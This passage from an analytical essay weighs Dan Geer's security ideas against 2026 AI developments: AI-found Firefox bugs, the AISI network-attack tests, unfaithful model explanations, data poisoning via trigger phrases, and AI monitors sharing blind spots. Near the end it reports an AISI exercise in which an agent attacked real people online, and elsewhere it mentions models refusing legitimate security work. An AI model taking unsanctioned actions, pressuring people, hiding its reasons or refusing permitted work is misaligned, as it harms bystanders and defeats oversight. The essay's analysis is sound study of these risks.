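Geer also acknowledged that instant repair leaves no time for a person to approve it, "meaning runaway trains". An automatic system that wrongly detects an attack on a power station's controls could shut them down before an engineer sees the alert. He said the strategy may be circular, since it protects people from software by relying on more software that they can't stop in time. Repair within minutes, with a person approving the riskiest steps, would keep much of the benefit.

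### What AI found in Firefox

Geer told the interviewer that a "natural experiment" in applying machine learning to security was about to begin, if it had not already. A machine learning tool had recently found a vulnerability that people had missed. He thought one such discovery mattered little except as a marker of when machine learning tools became able to make them.

By 2026 the numbers were much larger. Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs in version 148 of its Firefox browser after searching with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Version 150, in April, fixed 271 that Mozilla found with an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's announcement as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according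 to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and, under Project Glasswing, gave it to a small group of companies so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, according to eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox*. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, so a flaw can survive for decades even in code whose total number of flaws is falling.

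Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, took the view that vulnerabilities are sparse, to use Geer's term. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that he called the defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all". Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, expects the opposite. He told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that each new generation of models could find hundreds more flaws in the same basic software.

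Later figures don't settle the disagreement. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity and none critical, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Vulnerabilities clearly remained after six months of intensive searching, but the figure can't be compared directly with April's 271. The official advisory for Firefox 150 had just over 40 entries and credited only three to Claude, as SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* points out, and the 271 may include bugs that no attacker could exploit. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla used to group many of the memory bugs it found itself under one entry, but now lists each separately and also releases new versions more often. It warns that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

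The jump from 22 to 271 mostly reflects a better searcher, since two versions of a browser share most of their code. To learn how densely flaws occur, Mozilla could search one fixed version with successively stronger models and see whether each finds fewer new flaws. It could also date each flaw, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD. If most of the 167 were old, the browser already had more flaws than the spring search suggested, but if most were new, programmers were adding flaws as others were fixed.

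### Finding flaws faster than people install the fixes

A discovery protects users only after they install the fix. According to Healey, the first confirmed attack using a vulnerability came about ten months after its disclosure five years ago. He puts the gap now at three hours, while organisations take 243 days on average to patch. The three-hour figure can cover only flaws that somebody exploited, so an average unpatched machine is in less danger than the comparison implies. Still, an organisation that takes eight months to patch can't rely on attackers being slow. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn known vulnerabilities into eight distinct exploits within hours, for well under $20,000.

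More fixes also mean more work for the people who install them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, according to Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the developers of the Linux kernel patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Horne expected an unprecedented rise in incidents because AI can exploit at scale weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. When he spoke on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

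Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were not using new weaknesses. The two statements are compatible, because criminals can switch to AI tools without succeeding in more attacks overall. The statements also don't show whether the record number of repairs prevented any attacks.

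### The British network tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well models attack whole networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help.

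Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

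*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff or defensive AI to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also disabled one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Unlike most companies' networks, the test network was small and had no cloud services, real users or accumulated old equipment. Not all of these differences made the test easier, since old equipment and careless users usually help an intruder. AISI added that a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

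Another set of tests suggests that the models still have limits. The security testing company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Zero Energy shows that attacking a fairly well-protected network has become cheap. It doesn't measure the balance between attack and defence, because nobody was defending the network. A company could spend the same $168 on attacking its own network and then fix the weaknesses the model found. Whether that would be enough depends on how quickly the company could make the fixes, and on whether a second run would find another way in.

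### Who gains first, and who gains later

Most specialists writing about these models expect attackers to benefit first. Kevin Mandia, who founds and runs security companies, told Otto that one attacker can create work for millions of defenders and that speed magnifies the difference. Mandia and Stamos both work for firms that sell protection, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, but officials with nothing to sell agree with them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon began with a maxim from Thomas Dullien (known as Halvar Flake), who also explained why complexity is cheap: attackers' problems are all technical, while defenders' are political. An attacker loses nothing if their AI agent breaks things in a stranger's network,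 but a defender's agent has to keep the business running, so someone has to decide what it may change.

The case for defenders is that repairs last. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security), Schneier argues that attackers will never again have the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed. He expects software makers to build automatic searching and fixing into development, making new programs much safer. That would remove one of Geer's main reasons for expecting attackers to have a permanent advantage. Schneier accepts that the short term will be more dangerous, because many systems can't be patched and finding a flaw seems easier than fixing it. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security), his optimism depends on several unknowns, including how plentiful flaws are, how well AI learns to write secure code and how fast customers install updates.

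AI companies can also give defenders a head start by controlling access to their models, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. After many defenders complained that models refused legitimate security work, OpenAI offered vetted ones a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The head start may be short. Schneier notes that another company reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

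Healey thinks AI-driven defence may win eventually, after "years of hell". Until then, he expects it to protect mainly the richest organisations and the customers of a few large AI companies, and to leave out much industrial equipment, old hospital hardware and home routers. Geer's theory would predict a problem with this, because if most of the world relies on two or three companies to find and repair its flaws, those companies become a shared dependence. Healey mentions that the US government briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models in 2026. Every defender who relied on them would have lost protection at the same time.

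Other scholars reject the idea that either side has a general advantage. Rebecca Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), argued that the balance exists only between particular opponents with particular goals, skills and technology. She defined it by what each side gains from an operation minus what the operation costs. In her view, attackers often succeed because defenders manage their systems badly and because many attacks have simple aims, while causing precise physical damage is much harder. She estimated that Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, very likely cost its makers much more than it cost Iran. Healey agrees that, even with AI, spies will find it difficult to stay hidden for months inside a well-defended network.

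Slayton's argument weakens the claim that attackers have a structural advantage more than it weakens Geer's practical advice. If bad management explains most successful attacks, better management could end the advantage. But Geer could answer that complexity makes systems hard to manage, and that organisations have had decades to improve. The cheap runs against Zero Energy also suggest that it is becoming possible for anyone to buy the skill an attacker needs, which was a large part of the cost in Slayton's analysis.

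### What would count against Geer

A sustained change in costs could refute the claim that attackers have a permanent advantage, but a single year's results could not. AISI could run Zero Energy again with a team of defenders who have the same models and budget as the attackers. If the defenders usually won, and kept winning as both sides moved to newer models and larger, messier networks, it would be hard to believe Geer's claim that defenders have a structural handicap.

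Geer expects change to keep creating new flaws, so he would be wrong if stronger models found fewer and fewer serious flaws in widely used products such as Firefox while programmers kept adding features. The gains would also have to reach the clinics and factories that patch slowly, because attackers would still have plenty of targets if only browsers and large banks were safe.

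## Machine learning systems that cannot be questioned or fully tested

Organisations that let AI find and repair their flaws come to depend on the AI as well. Geer set out his conditions for such dependence in his 2017 USENIX column, five years before ChatGPT was released, and made them stricter in the 2018 essay.

### Explaining causes and controlling outcomes

Geer distinguishes models meant to explain how nature works from models meant only to control a process. An explanatory model needs as few inputs as possible, because each input is a claim about a cause. Newton's F = ma has two, mass and acceleration. Someone who only wants to control a process can use thousands of overlapping inputs, as econometric models do, without caring what each contributes. Geer's example from security is anomaly detection, in which a product flags any event outside the usual range, whatever caused it.

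Correlated inputs make a model's coefficients hard to interpret. Suppose two inputs, x and z, have always had equal values. The formulas y = 2x, y = x + z and y = 5x − 3z then fit the records equally well, so the 5 in the third doesn't show that x matters most. Their predictions differ only when x and z differ. If an attacker raises x by 1 and leaves z alone, the predicted value of y rises by 2, 1 and 5 respectively.

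Geer returned to the distinction with two founders of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which studies AI security. McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024) wrote in *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off* that the parameters of a model built for control "have an effect but have no meaning", which makes generative AI harder to explain. That is right about single parameters, but researchers can look for patterns across many parameters and change them to see what happens.

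Geer puts himself "in the control camp". He still wants to be able to ask an algorithm why it did something and get a meaningful answer, but he admits that having both is difficult.

### How a useful system becomes hard to withdraw

The column explains how people could lose that ability without deciding to give it up. The more they want some automation, the more data they give it. More data makes efficient processing more important, because computing power never catches up with the amount of data. Geer argues that the more efficient an algorithm becomes, the harder it is to know what it is really doing. Past some level of dependence, "there can be no going back".

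The link from efficiency to opacity is the weakest. A fast method of sorting a list can be as easy to understand as a slow one. Language models are opaque mainly because training sets billions of parameters whose values no programmer chose, and a wasteful training method would leave them just as opaque. The last link depends on whether people keep the ability to work without the model. A bank that replaced all its loan officers with a model would have to hire and train new ones before withdrawing it, while a bank that kept some could withdraw it in a week. By 2018 Geer had softened the point, writing that going back would be costly, "if even possible".

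### The rule about asking why

Geer wants algorithms to have what he calls interrogatability, meaning that people can ask an algorithm why it made a decision and get a useful answer. In the 2018 essay, he set the rule that nobody should ever trust an algorithm derived from machine learning unless people can usefully examine the "Why?" of its decisions on demand. In his view, designers have to build in interrogatability before society depends on the algorithm.

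He also named three conditions, any one of which makes an algorithm autonomous: people can't question it, can't correct it or can't locate it. By this definition, a fraud filter would be autonomous if nobody could find out why it blocked a payment, even if it ran on one known server and engineers could retrain it in an afternoon. Most people would call that filter opaque but under control. The conditions work better as separate ways of losing control, and Geer expects combinations to be worse than any one alone. An operator who can't question a system can still switch it off if they know where it is running.

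Geer's reason for the rule is partly political. If someone asks why a self-driving car killed its passenger, the answer might be that there were 15 people on the sidewalk. He says human self-determination requires that there be an answer, even an unwelcome one. He also thinks it prudent to assume that algorithms will learn to lie. This is a problem for his rule, because an answer is useful only if people can check it.

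### When automation adds risk

Geer offers a simple test in the column for deciding when to automate. Automation increases risk when it replaces available "sentience", by which he seems to mean human judgment, and it can reduce risk where no such judgment was available. An alarm that works reasonably well can only help on a hospital ward that nobody watches at night. The same alarm could make patients less safe if it replaces a night nurse.

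The test does not consider how good the available human judgment is. A tired nurse with 40 patients may miss more than the alarm does. Geer recognises this problem when he asks how to legally protect people who made worse mistakes than an algorithm would have. He also cites a forecast of 45 trillion networked sensors by 2035, which he says would be too many for anyone to supervise. He leaves open whether automation in security is a danger or, because there are too few capable people, a necessity.

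Keeping a person in the loop helps only if that person can judge what they see. Geer advises people to use data they have some feel for, so that their presence is useful. An analyst who has to approve 500 alerts an hour has about seven seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them.

### Whether models give their real reasons

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer, so it seems to pass Geer's test, but even a fluent explanation can leave out what changed the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such explanations are accurate. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude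 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. The figures may not hold for later models.

Researchers can also examine the computation directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. It had probably learned that explanation from human writing.

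This was progress towards interrogatability, but the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Anthropic said that understanding even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. That falls well short of examination "on demand". Read strictly, Geer's rule would have kept these models out of any job that required trust.

People misreport their reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson collected experiments in which people confidently gave wrong explanations of their own behaviour, and society trusts people anyway. However, a bank with 50 loan officers has 50 sets of hidden tendencies, some of which cancel out, whereas a single model's hidden tendencies affect every applicant.

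### Checking the answer instead

Some answers can be checked without an explanation from whoever produced them. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People still have to confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and they have to trust Lean's small core program, but they don't have to know how Claude found the steps.

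Geer's rule is therefore too strict as a general condition for trust. His more basic principle, that people should not trust an algorithm they can't verify, still holds if checking the algorithm's output counts as verifying it.

Most jobs that people give to AI have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, because nobody can write down exactly what a correct answer is. A bank, for example, can't formally define a good lending decision. It learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid, but not whether those it rejected would have. In medicine, the outcome may show that the advice was wrong, but too late for the patient. Software is an intermediate case, because tests can confirm that a program works but not, as Schneier argued in 1999, that it is secure.

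Even then, people can often check part of the output. A payment system can refuse every transfer above a fixed limit, regardless of how the model produced the request. The limit caps the loss from each mistake, but checks like this don't help a customer who wants to know why the bank refused a loan. Geer's political argument for explanations applies most strongly to decisions like the loan refusal.

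### Source data instead of source code

An ordinary program's source code is the fullest record of what the program does. Careful companies keep old versions of the code, along with the tools used to build it, so that they can rebuild an old release and find the cause of a flaw. McGraw and colleagues argued that for language models "what matters more is not source code but source data", meaning the training data, and that developers need similar records and tools for data.

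The comparison has limits. Nobody can read a trillion words and work out how the resulting model will behave, as a programmer can with a line of code. Later training and the permissions a company gives the model also affect its behavior. The Atlantic Council (2025), a US think tank, warned that policymakers tend to focus on one kind of AI data at a time, such as training data around 2017 and model weights more recently, which can lead to unbalanced policy.

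The records would still help when something goes wrong, but few customers could use them. McGraw and colleagues describe a "data feudalism" in which a few companies keep the best data to themselves and everyone else builds on models they can't inspect.

#### Poisoned data

The essay also warns that the generality that makes these models valuable exposes them to manipulation. A model that learns from the whole internet also learns from whatever an attacker posts there. The essay suggests that many users would be safer with smaller, more specialised models.

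Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that attackers did not need more poisoned documents when the training set was larger. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and mixed in documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when given the trigger, though 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only about 1.6 of every million of its tokens (the word fragments that a model processes).

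An attacker can easily publish 250 web pages, so the result strongly supports the emphasis on source data. It doesn't show that an attacker could as easily make a much larger model leak passwords, which is a subtler behaviour than producing gibberish. A developer's filters might also remove the pages before training. To test the claim about generality, researchers would have to poison general and specialised models in the same way and compare them.

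#### Recursive pollution

McGraw and colleagues use the term "recursive pollution" for what happens when model output, including its errors, ends up in the data used to train later models. They say only companies that collected their data by 2021 have a copy of the internet free of this pollution.

They cite *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024). When each generation of a model was trained on the previous generation's output, rare cases disappeared first and the text later degenerated. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval building produced a list of jackrabbits.

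This depends on whether the original data are kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two approaches, one that replaces the old data in each round and one that adds new data to the old. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error after n rounds n times as large as after the first. If the old data are kept, the error grows only as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, and never exceeds about 1.64 times the first error. Human writing from before 2021 is still on the internet, so total collapse is unlikely.

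Milder damage is still possible. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that even 1 percent of synthetic data can, in some settings, stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The simple model also treats errors as random noise, but a false claim that many systems repeat isn't random. The harm should be smallest where developers can check output before training on it. For example, they can use the proof checker Lean to filter out invalid mathematical proofs.

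#### Whether the output is reasoning

The essay is less convincing when it says that a language model's output may look like logic, understanding and reasoning "but it is not". If reasoning means drawing valid inferences that lead to a new conclusion, the Riemann proof refutes the claim. Lean confirmed the inferences, and the model couldn't have copied a proof that nobody had written. Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, but people who reason also get help. The proof doesn't settle the matter if reasoning requires conscious understanding, but a security engineer doesn't need to settle it.

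Underestimating these systems is also risky, because a defender who believes a model only recombines old text might not prepare for an attack nobody has used before. The essay's more practical warning, that models can be confidently wrong, applies whether or not they reason.

### Testing software that gives varying answers

In the late 2024 interview with The Cipher Brief, Geer discussed how companies release these systems. Programmers expect the same input to give the same output, but generative AI is "stochastic all the way down", and turning off the randomness removes much of its value. The randomness makes debugging harder, because engineers usually start by reproducing the failure. If a model fails once in 1,000 runs, someone who repeats the prompt 100 times has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it fail. After a repair, they would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95 percent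 confident that the rate had fallen below one in 1,000.

Geer also worried that software could be changing all the time without his seeing it. A model's answers can vary randomly even when the model hasn't changed, and this variation can hide a change that the provider makes. A customer could watch for such changes by asking the same few hundred questions every day and looking for shifts in the pattern of answers.

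Geer doubted that any laboratory test could represent what happens when a company releases something like ChatGPT to the world. He said that testing AI may be possible only "in live action" and suggested clinical trials as a model. A trial starts with a small group under controlled conditions, compares it with a group that gets a placebo, follows the patients over time and has rules for stopping early. An AI company could similarly give a new model to 1 percent of its users, chosen at random, and withdraw it if their accounts were broken into more often than other users'.

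However, software changes from week to week, while a drug stays the same during its trial. Unlike a drug, software also has attackers, who may wait until a product is everywhere before they use what they know. A small trial also can't reveal the failures that concern Geer most. If a model used by 1 percent of hospitals stops working, the other 99 percent can take their patients. When asked how trials of digital systems would work in detail, Geer said that perhaps he should write something.

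Realistic tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes a report by the UK AI Security Institute on a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Developers therefore have to balance realism against containment, and a staged release should begin by limiting what the system can reach as well as how many people use it.

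### One AI watching another

Geer asked in the interview whether a random system needs a second AI to watch it, and how much power that would take. It might be half as much again, he said, or twice or ten times as much. The amount depends on the design, since a small model that reads only the final actions uses far less power than a large one that reads everything. A bigger problem is that the second AI may make the same mistakes as the first.

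*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

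Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 2 percent of cases and its monitor misses 5 percent of harmful actions. If the monitor's misses are independent of the model's errors, a harmful action gets through in one of every 1,000 cases. If the two models share so many blind spots that the monitor misses half of these actions, one gets through in every 100 cases. The monitor still halves the harm, but a company that had tested it on unrelated examples would expect only a tenth as many harmful actions to get through.

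Buying the monitor from another company helps only somewhat. Geer's principle of diversity of mechanism is a reason to add a different kind of check, such as a fixed spending limit or a person who knows the work.

Correlated errors also matter where no model checks another. Kim and colleagues included a task in which models screened job applicants. If most employers use models with similar errors, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects may be rejected nearly everywhere. Geer had quoted early evidence of correlated errors in the 2017 column. An invisible change to an image that fooled one neural network could also fool another trained on different data. A few widely used models could therefore become a singleton technology in his sense even if several companies sell them.

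### No meter for AI security

Buyers have little information for comparing the security of these systems, and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that benchmarks don't provide it. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in training data, and researchers at UC Berkeley got near-perfect scores on eight prominent tests of AI agents without completing a single task. A good score on security tasks also doesn't show that the model itself is secure.

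The institute compares the field to software security in 1998, when specialists concentrated on one kind of bug and on trying to break into finished products. They later learned to examine designs and to assess how companies build software. The institute recommends the same for AI, along with cleaner training data. Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*, called the institute's report good. Fortune (2026) found little agreement on what it would mean to measure whether an AI system is secure.

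The institute's case is strongest against using a high score as proof of safety. A buyer can still learn from a failed test, because one successful break-in shows that a system is insecure. In the interview, Geer was more hopeful about rough measures, saying that even a scale that only ranked software by fragility would be very useful.

Geer is not an author of the 2026 report, which McGraw's CV (2026) credits to McGraw, Harold Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett. Its conclusions are therefore not evidence of what Geer thinks now. His last known statements on AI are from the late 2024 interview. He said then that an essay on source data and its implications would appear in January or February, but it is unclear whether he published it.
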